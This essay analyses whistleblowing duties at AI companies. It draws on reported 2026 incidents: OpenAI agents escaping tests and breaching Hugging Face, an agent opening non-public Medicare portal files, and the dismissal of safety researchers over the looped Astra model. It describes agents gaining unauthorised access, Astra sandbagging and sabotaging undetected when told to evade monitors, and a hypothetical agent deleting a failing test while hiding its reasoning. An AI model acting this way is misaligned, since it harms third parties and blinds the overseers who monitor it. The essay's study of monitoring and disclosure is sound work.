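In October OpenAI published the results of running its new monitoring system on records of the July incident, a test that bears on what the company could have done with the employees' warning. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI believes this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In August the company had said, less precisely, that its monitors would have paged the team more than a day before the breach.

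If this is right, the employees had complained about something that mattered, and executives could have acted on it. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought when its staff used models for coding, so it could have extended some version of that monitoring to the hacking tests in the spring.

But the replay cannot show that this earlier version would have caught the agents, because OpenAI built the new system after the breach, knowing what had happened. In August the company said it had used hindsight to make the monitors in its own investigation better at finding this kind of behaviour, and the new system probably benefited from the same lessons. A known incident is easier to catch than a future one, which may look different.

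The replay also doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms. OpenAI's investigators reviewed millions of records of models at work. If a monitor wrongly flagged one record in 10,000, it would produce 100 false alarms for every million records. Responders dealing with that many false alarms would be tempted to dismiss a real one.

They might also have recognised a real problem and carried on. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert and responders connected it to the right test, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. The replay assumes that people would have acted differently in July. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule may matter as much as the monitors, because responders can no longer let a test continue just because they are unsure whether an alert is real.

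A real incident in September is better evidence for the new system. When a model reached the internet during training, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began looking at the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI's later review found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected, DT Next reports. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses during three weeks of testing the company's safeguards, according to RBC-Ukraine.

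### The Medicare portal

Another incident that summer shows more clearly who could have used a warning. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files and 10 to 40 days after the company found out.

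The argument from knowledge would apply far more easily to an employee who learned of the incident in August than to the two who had emailed their executives. The agent had already opened the files, so she would not have had to predict anything. If the government had not noticed, it had no easy way to find out. A warning would have let officials check their records, close the gap in the portal and decide whether they needed to tell anyone whose information was in the files. The danger also had an identifiable victim, as in *Tarasoff*.

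Her first step would have been to ask her managers when they planned to tell Australia. A company may need several days to confirm what an agent did, and a hasty private message could give officials wrong information. That excuse is less convincing after several weeks. OpenAI had moved quickly in July. It told a program's maker about a flaw one day after investigating an outage, and it told Hugging Face about the agents on the day it linked them to the attack. If her managers had refused to notify Australia at all, she would have had a strong duty to do it herself, but no need to tell the public first.

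The company's delay in August and September matters less, though, than the weeks in which apparently nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done, and so nobody could warn anyone about it. Better monitoring might have revealed the incident in June, when officials could have acted on it almost at once.

This makes knowledge of poor monitoring important even to someone who knows of no incident, because she can see that the company's silence is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. If the executives who reportedly put speed ahead of monitoring understood what they might be missing, they are open to the same moral criticism as a manufacturer that refuses to run an obvious test.

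### Knowing a company's practices and knowing its models

Outsiders usually know less about a company's safety practices than about what its models can do. They can learn what a model can do by using it after release, or by using a rival's equally good model, but neither helps them find out whether the company monitored its own model during earlier tests. Published research explains how to monitor an agent, but it doesn't show whether a particular company does so.

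Outsiders can discover some weaknesses. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, used a model made by Anthropic to help them find a way into OpenAI's systems. They said this access could have let them read employees' internal messages. OpenAI's chief information security officer at first called their efforts "pretty sad". He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Hacktron could test OpenAI's defences from outside, but it would have been much harder for them to learn whether anyone inside was reading the agents' logs.

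Outside evaluators can find out more, but only from what the company lets them examine. METR and Redwood's investigators could not have assessed the state of monitoring in the spring from records that began on 26 June. Companies can also describe their practices publicly, as OpenAI did in November, but readers can't verify a description of monitoring from the text alone, as they could a mathematical proof.

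Such knowledge is also more useful than knowledge of capability when someone has authority over the company. Mozilla could do little with the news that Mythos Preview was good at hacking until it had the model or a list of flaws. But a director who learns that OpenAI is running a hacking test without monitors can order staff to pause it until the monitors are working. She doesn't need to know how the model was built or what its successor will do, and the employee can tell her without revealing a training method to rivals.

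Warnings about incidents are most useful to victims, while warnings about practices are most useful to boards and regulators. If the two employees had told Hugging Face in May that OpenAI monitored its tests poorly, the company could have checked its defences, but it would have had no particular reason to expect an attack. Australia could have done much more with a report that an agent had opened certain files on a certain day.

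Knowing what a model can do still matters alongside either kind of knowledge. Poor monitoring became dangerous at OpenAI because the agents could break into well-defended systems, whereas poor monitoring of a model that can barely write a program threatens almost nobody. An employee who wants a director to act must therefore explain both what the model can do and what the company is failing to watch. That information would also interest a thief or a hostile government, so the employee has good reason to take it to someone who can fix the problem before telling a newspaper.

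## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers: confidentiality and outside evaluators

Investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack from reasoning that OpenAI's agents had written down. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been trying to keep such reasoning readable in future models. The company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they had given nothing confidential to anyone outside. Employees in their position have promised to keep secrets, but some can still share a concern with an outside evaluator, an independent body that a company allows to examine its models or safety practices.

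### Two accounts of the dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that improved its performance but made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt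 as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs. Some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI must have dismissed the three researchers between 28 September and 1 October, and looked at their phones about a week before that, though press reports leave the date unclear. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* puts the dismissals around the start of October. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company confirmed them on Thursday 1 October, and on 8 and 9 October both sides wrote that they had happened "last week". Many articles appeared only on 9 October, when OpenAI answered a public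 letter from the researchers.

Each researcher reported a different explanation for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Jasmine Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked, nearly a year earlier. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company did not object to the access itself, which makes the reason for Wang's dismissal harder to identify.

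According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that their investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They gave no details and denied that the researchers' safety concerns had played any part in the firings. The three researchers and Greenblatt denied leaking to The Information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni added that The Information's article had undermined their work, because they were trying to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

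The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. An employer can have good reasons to keep personnel matters from the public, but those reasons would not explain withholding this information from the researchers themselves. Neither side can use the disappearing messages to prove what the researchers told Greenblatt. Korbak called the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice. OpenAI said that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

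Both accounts could also be partly true. The letter describes rules for the investigation that OpenAI was still writing during the work. Someone could have broken one of them by discussing a permitted subject on the wrong app, without revealing any secret. House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asking what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November, Constantin reports. By their own account, the researchers were not whistleblowers, because they believed they had OpenAI's permission.

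### Why the design of GPT-6 Astra mattered

A language model runs calculations in a stack of layers, one after another, before it writes the next word or part of a word. In a looped model, or model with recurrent depth, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, so the same layers run two or more times before the model writes anything. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory.

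People cannot read these extra calculations, and a model that does more of them may need to write less. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests and decides to delete one that keeps failing. An ordinary model might write in its chain of thought that deleting the test is quicker and that nobody will check, and a monitor would notice. A model that makes the decision in its internal calculations might write only that it is removing an outdated test.

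Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. He wrote that information in Astra passed through less than twice as many steps per word as in GPT-4. He expected monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to such design changes. Several of the critics Kahn (2026) interviewed for *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* worried less about Astra itself than about what would happen if other companies copied the technique and took it further.

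On 3 September, two days after the leak, OpenAI published its own findings about monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. These results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The overview did not describe the looped design.

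The general idea behind that design was already public. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues released a looped model for anyone to study, and a team at the Chinese company ByteDance released a family of them, called Ouro. Other researchers had published ways for models to reason in internal numbers instead of words. Before joining OpenAI, the three dismissed researchers had helped to publicise the danger by starting a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It raised the possibility that looped models would have less need to write out their reasoning, and its co-authors included leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

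Whether looping really makes a model harder to monitor was still uncertain in October 2026. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested small Ouro models at the University of Illinois. (The first author is Han Wang, not Jasmine Wang.) In one kind of task, they gave a model a question along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. They then told the model to hide the fact that it had used the guess, and had a second model read the chain of thought to see whether it gave this away. Their score for how well the monitoring worked is

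M = min(F / R, 1), where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

p₁ is the share of questions the model gets right with the hint, and p₀ is the share it gets right without it. R is therefore the share of correct answers that we can credit to the hint, and F is the share of correct answers in which the monitor detects the model relying on it. If a model gets 80 per cent right with hints and 40 per cent without, at least half its correct answers depend on the hint. If the monitor detects the model using the hint in 30 per cent of its correct answers, the monitor scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent.

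When the researchers raised the number of loops from four to eight in the smaller Ouro model, the score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science questions. However, the score changed little on five of the eight kinds of task, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These models are also far smaller than Astra, so the study gives some support to the worry but does not show what caused Astra's results.

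The reason monitoring fails matters for policy. Companies can agree to avoid looping if it makes models harder to monitor, but an agreement about designs will achieve much less if the main cause is that models are getting more capable. The leak therefore gave legislators and rival companies useful information that OpenAI's overview left out. It was less useful to customers deciding how far to trust Astra, who needed to know how much the monitors missed. OpenAI told them that two days later.

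### What confidentiality protects

A company shows its staff secret designs only because they have promised not to pass them on. An employee who reveals those designs breaks the promise that gave them access, which is wrong even when nobody loses money.

But a promise to one person can't cancel a duty owed to another. Suppose a caretaker promises a landlord never to discuss the building with outsiders, and later finds that the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide into a flat. If she owes the tenants a warning, only they could release her from that duty, and they took no part in the promise. The landlord might object that she saw the boiler only because she made the promise, so the tenants are no worse off than if she had turned down the job. That is true, but the gas is just as dangerous to them however she learned of it, and she can now save their lives by knocking on their door.

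The caretaker's promise still affects how she should give the warning. She should also call the landlord if there is time, and she should not tell the tenants about his debts. The promise matters more when the danger is doubtful. A caretaker who thinks that boilers of this type may cause trouble in ten years has no clear duty to weigh against her promise. An AI employee who dislikes a design because of what later models may do with it is more like her than like the caretaker who has found a leak.

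Trade secrets matter because research is expensive, and a rival who gets the results for nothing gains an unfair advantage. But protecting a company from that does not justify leaving people in serious danger. An employee can usually warn the public without revealing trade secrets. If an OpenAI researcher had said in August that the monitors were missing more of what the new model did, she would have done the company little harm and told the public what it most needed to know. She could have left out the details of how Astra's layers loop, which would mainly have helped competitors.

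As with Q*, a leak could also have encouraged rivals to try the method. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race toward designs that people cannot monitor, and the dismissed researchers quoted him approvingly. Here the company's commercial interest in secrecy partly overlaps with the public's interest in safety.

Protection against theft is a stronger reason for secrecy than profit, because a thief could do harm with a dangerous model and its owner couldn't get it back. According to OpenAI, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Every private phone that holds details about such a model gives spies another place to look. A grave danger could still justify this risk, but only if the employee tells only a few chosen people, uses a secure channel and leaves out anything a thief could use.

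Fear of theft is a good argument for rules about which apps employees use and what files they send, but not for silence about test results, which are of little help to anyone trying to steal a model. It also does not entitle a company to read all of an employee's private messages. A company that suspects a leak has a reason to look at the relevant chats, but the same phone may hold a conversation with a lawyer or a regulator.

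Companies also need confidentiality so that colleagues will be frank with one another. A scientist who expects to read her doubts in a newspaper will stop writing them down, and the next person to run the test will not know about them. Justice Clark made much the same argument about patients in *Tarasoff*. An employee can limit the damage by reporting what a test showed and leaving out who said what about it.

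Punishment can also make employees less frank. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is easy to believe. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Jasmine Wang warning those still at the company that "you could be next, without being told why." Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, employees who don't know those reasons can't tell which conversations are safe.

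### Telling an outside evaluator

Unlike newspaper readers, staff at an evaluator such as METR can understand a disturbing test result, ask for the rest of the data and find out whether there is an innocent explanation. If the company has agreed to the arrangement, an employee who reports to the evaluator also keeps her promise of confidentiality.

Balesni's work in the summer of 2026 is an example of this. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing down their reasoning. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. On this account, he took a general worry to the people who could act on it,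 which is what an insider should do under the argument from knowledge.

Companies have begun to make such access routine. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff "employee-like access", including hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times. It told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories. These included model architectures (the designs of its models), which Anthropic considered especially likely to leak.

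This exception leaves a gap where the Astra dispute arose. An Anthropic engineer who feared that a new looped design would make models impossible to monitor could not explain the design to METR under these terms. She could presumably still report that the monitors were catching less, and METR could test that without knowing how the model worked. Such a test could establish that there was a problem, but METR would find it much harder to tell whether the design was to blame, and so whether the next model would be worse. The Illinois researchers could investigate the cause only because they could change the number of loops themselves.

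Anthropic's reason has some merit, since each additional person who knows a design makes a leak more likely. But a company could reduce that risk without excluding the subject altogether. For example, it could let two named evaluators read the design documents in its offices without taking copies.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also widen outside evaluators' access. In October the company said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. A similar tension had arisen over METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would see too little.

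Redactions may hide only details that would help an attacker, but readers cannot check this. If METR learns of a serious weakness and OpenAI removes it from the public report, the people at risk will not learn of it from the report. METR can press OpenAI to fix the problem but cannot order it to. METR also has a reason to be careful about how hard it presses, because it needs OpenAI's permission to work inside the company.

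The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they were completing contracts with outside assessors and agreed that models need to remain monitorable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. The contracts will be better evidence, particularly if they specify what employees may tell evaluators and through which channels. Without such a rule, employees who know the most about a problem may be the most afraid to mention it.

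### What the law protects in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to companies that train the largest models, took effect in January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It is still pending, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online channel for confidential and anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

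| Law | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem |
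| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and independent contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law involving AI, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with power to act |
| EU directive and AI Office channel | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities or the AI Office, and in some circumstances the public |

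SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A company may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. This is part of what the signatories of the 2024 open letter had asked for.

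The three OpenAI researchers probably had the right kind of job to qualify for the act's protection. If they could show that a protected complaint to a manager had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. It would be harder to show that they had reasonable cause to believe the complaint revealed a specific and substantial danger, because a worry that models in general are becoming harder to monitor may not be specific enough. The act would not protect what they told Greenblatt, because neither METR nor Redwood is on its list of recipients.

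Oddly, an employee has legal protection if she tells the attorney general, whose lawyers may not understand the evidence, but not if she tells an evaluator who would understand it. The federal bill would leave the same gap. A legislature could close it by adding approved evaluators to the list of people to whom employees may legally report, on condition that the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.

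SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Officials may therefore learn about a danger posed by an unreleased model even if no employee speaks up. But the company writes the summary, and the public has no right to see it.

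The requirement still makes some warnings far more useful. Suppose a tester knows that an internal model switched off its monitors, that her company included this in its risk assessment, and that the summary omits it. She can tell the attorney general that the company sent the state a misleading document, and say which file would prove it, without having to persuade anyone that AI is dangerous.

SB 53's special protections would not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who knew the same thing, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the law to the government. She would have much less protection if she reported a danger that broke no law. The pending federal bill would cover all employees and would protect reports of a failure to respond to a serious danger, even if nothing illegal had happened. It would also forbid employers from making staff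 sign away these rights.

American trade-secret law already limits confidentiality in a similar way. Since 2016 it has protected people from liability when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Legislators evidently thought that a private promise should not keep certain facts from the authorities.

European law goes further by protecting someone who goes public if she has already told the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. This resembles De George's requirement to try closer channels first, with an exception for emergencies. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco can probably send a report to the AI Office, but if she is fired for it, she is unlikely to get her job back under a European directive.

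### Personal cost and the duty to speak

Under the argument from knowledge, people are excused from giving warnings that would demand too much of them. Legal protection makes a warning less demanding, so it can turn an admirable act into a required one. The tester who can prove that her company misled the state can report it to someone with the power to act, and she has a good claim to compensation if the company fires her. So if the danger is grave, she would need an unusual reason to keep quiet.

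Legal protection helps less than it seems to, though. A lawsuit can take years, during which a fired employee needs a salary and may need an employer to sponsor her visa. The federal bill would offer reinstatement and double back pay, but a court can't make other companies in a small industry want to hire her. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, and within days newspapers around the world had printed his name beside an accusation that he had mishandled secrets. He and his colleagues say they were treated this way for conversations that were part of their jobs.

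An employee who gives test results to METR without permission risks the same treatment, and no statute would protect her. Whether she has a duty to do it depends on the danger. No one could demand that she report a new design because it may encourage bad habits in the industry, and doing so might well be wrong if she had to reveal the design itself. But if she knew that AI agents were breaking into a hospital's computers and that her managers had decided not to tell the hospital, losing her job would not be a good enough reason to stay silent. She should tell the hospital directly, as with the Medicare portal.

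Employers control much of what employees risk by speaking out, so a company that frightens its staff into silence can excuse them from warnings they would otherwise owe. Executives aren't excused, and if they know that people are afraid to report dangers and do nothing about it, they share responsibility for the harm that a report would have prevented. They could easily reduce this fear by writing down which outsiders employees may talk to, about what, and on which app, and by telling anyone they dismiss under those rules exactly which rule that person broke.

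## Jacob Coxon's resignation: reporting what colleagues believe

On 8 September 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He reported what his colleagues believed, but published no test result, incident or design. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

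### What Coxon said and who confirmed it

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because they believed no rival would do it as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time" and that these were their literal words.

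All of those statements report what people inside the companies believe. His accusation that neither company was acting responsibly is a judgement, which he supported mainly with public information, such as the race between the companies and that summer's break-ins by AI agents. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that competition would make it do so. He also told her that models detecting when someone is testing them was now "just a daily fact" of the work. Researchers had already published examples of this, so he mainly added that it had become routine.

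Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led its research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another research leader there, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third current employee, the safety researcher Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

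Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closest to new information. Outside researchers could tell that nobody had published a reliable way to align superintelligence, but not whether Anthropic had an unpublished one. Hubinger, the person best placed to know, said that it did not.

The journalist Ian Krietzberg objected that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing non-public about either company's practices. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes Krietzberg and also complains that Coxon offered no emails, no examples and no project that someone could shut down. Both are right that Coxon revealed nothing new about practices. But colleagues' beliefs can also be non-public information, for example if a senior researcher sounds calm in interviews but tells her colleagues that she is frightened.

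### What the New York City Council heard

On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten bills to regulate AI. Coxon testified voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, testified under subpoena. The table sorts their main statements, as reported in Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026) and Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026).

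| Speaker | Statement | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and people no longer check it very carefully | Fact. Anthropic had already published the first half about itself |
| Coxon | On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Judgement, mostly on public facts |
| Kokotajlo | The agents that broke into Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, and OpenAI took days to find out what they had done | Judgement on an incident that OpenAI had disclosed |
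| Turner | Google signed a Pentagon contract while policy executives were still reviewing the 25 pages of terms and safeguards he had proposed | Fact, which he had first published in July |
| Turner | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three | Judgement |

Coxon's remark about unchecked code was probably the most useful to a regulator, who could ask for the review records. Kokotajlo was no longer at OpenAI when the breach happened, so he was in much the same position as any expert who had read the published reports. His past employment adds little to his argument, though the argument is no worse for that.

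New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer had a point, since a company can refuse to train a model it may not control without first estimating the odds. But legislators have to decide what burdens a danger justifies, and a 20 per cent chance would justify far heavier ones than a 1 per cent chance.

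Anthropic's representative gave no figure either, although four weeks earlier Hubinger had posted his own. The council could therefore learn from one employee's personal account something his employer did not tell it officially.

### How a belief can be private when the science is public

Suppose a city publishes hygiene scores for its restaurants, and anyone can read about how oysters spoil. A waiter at one restaurant knows that the cooks never eat the oysters. He may not know what is wrong with them, but his customers would want to know that the cooks avoid them, and they couldn't learn this from the scores or the biology.

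Anyone can read the research on why advanced AI may be hard to control, but it doesn't show whether the people building these systems find it convincing. Their beliefs are evidence about the danger because they may reflect results that outsiders haven't seen.

A report of what colleagues believe is also evidence about the company, whether or not the belief is true. If executives think their product has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and keep building it, they are willing to impose that risk on other people. Legislators could treat that willingness as a reason for outside supervision without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

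### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company Exxon's view of global warming is a well-documented example of a private belief about public science. In 2015 journalists discovered internal memos showing that the company had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet with dramatic effects. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts had been in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science*.

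Researchers went through more than 100 reports by Exxon scientists from 1977 to 2014 and found 12 documents that contained climate projections, according to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. Some projections came from the Exxon scientists' own models, and others they had reproduced from outside research. The researchers compared the projections with the warming that followed, both directly and after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels. Depending on the comparison, 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 °C per decade, plus or minus 0.04 °C.

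In a conference summary of the same work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) report that the projections agreed with those of independent academic and government scientists and were at least as skilful. A diligent reader of scientific journals in the 1980s could therefore have learned roughly as much about warming as Exxon's managers knew, but not, from the company's advertising, that its own scientists agreed with the independent ones. For example, according to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, Exxon's scientists had rejected the idea of a coming ice age, while Mobil and later ExxonMobil encouraged the public to believe that scientists in the 1970s had expected one.

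Supran and Oreskes had already measured this contrast in 2017. About 80 per cent of the internal ExxonMobil documents they studied acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 per cent of the company's advertorials (paid articles in newspapers) did so, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone. It says critics pick out isolated statements by employees, and that its scientists published their research openly.

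Exxon's scientists did publish papers in a scientific journal, but a motorist who read the company's advertisements had no reason to look up the papers. An Exxon scientist who had spoken out in the 1980s would have taught climatologists very little, but she could have made the advertisements much less persuasive, some thirty years before the memos came to light.

### How far the comparison holds

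AI companies have been far more open about danger than Exxon was. In June 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement and urged an industry-wide pause (Fortune, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. Before Coxon resigned, anyone who read the news could have known that many people building AI were afraid of it.

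Only insiders knew how afraid they were. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, and Marks is right that senior people worry most, then outsiders who take public statements at face value underestimate that fear. Neither man offered documents to prove this, so readers of Coxon's thread had to trust his account of private conversations. Supran and Oreskes, by contrast, could compare Exxon's memos with its advertisements.

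The beliefs also differ in how well they are supported. Exxon's scientists used physical models to predict a rate of warming, which anyone could later check against measured temperatures. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, and many serious researchers put the risk far lower. His estimate also can't be checked against past cases, because AI has never caused an extinction. The Exxon documents show that a company can privately accept a danger it publicly disputes, but the accuracy of Exxon's forecasts is no reason to think that AI employees' forecasts are accurate too.

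### How much an insider's alarm should change an outsider's mind

What an outsider should learn from an alarm depends on how likely the alarm would be if the danger were real, compared with how likely it would be if the danger were not. As a formula,

odds(D | A) = odds(D) × P(A | D) / P(A | not D)

D means that the danger is real, and A means that someone raises the alarm. The odds on the right are the outsider's odds before hearing the alarm. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, even a frightening alarm is no evidence that the danger is real.

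Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 AI companies are building something gravely dangerous. An outsider would then start by giving any one company a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Each company has thousands of employees, some of them anxious, so a public resignation like Coxon's occurs at 570 of the 950 other companies as well as at 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. Of the 615 companies with such a resignation, 45 are dangerous, or about 7 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the resignation gives the outsider hardly any more reason to worry.

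Suppose instead that a company's head of alignment publicly admits that the company has no plan for controlling what it is building. This happens at 30 of the dangerous companies and 95 of the others. The chance that a company with such an admission is dangerous is 30 ÷ 125, or 24 per cent. The admission is less common than the resignation at dangerous companies, but it is stronger evidence because it is so much less common at harmless ones.

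The statements by Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are not fully independent evidence of danger. All three worked at the same company and had presumably seen much of the same evidence, and two of them were replying to the third. If three employees raised the alarm independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 3.4 and the outsider's estimate would rise from 5 to about 15 per cent. The combined ratio for these three may not be much above 1.5. Their statements are much better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, because Hubinger and Marks could each speak for themselves.

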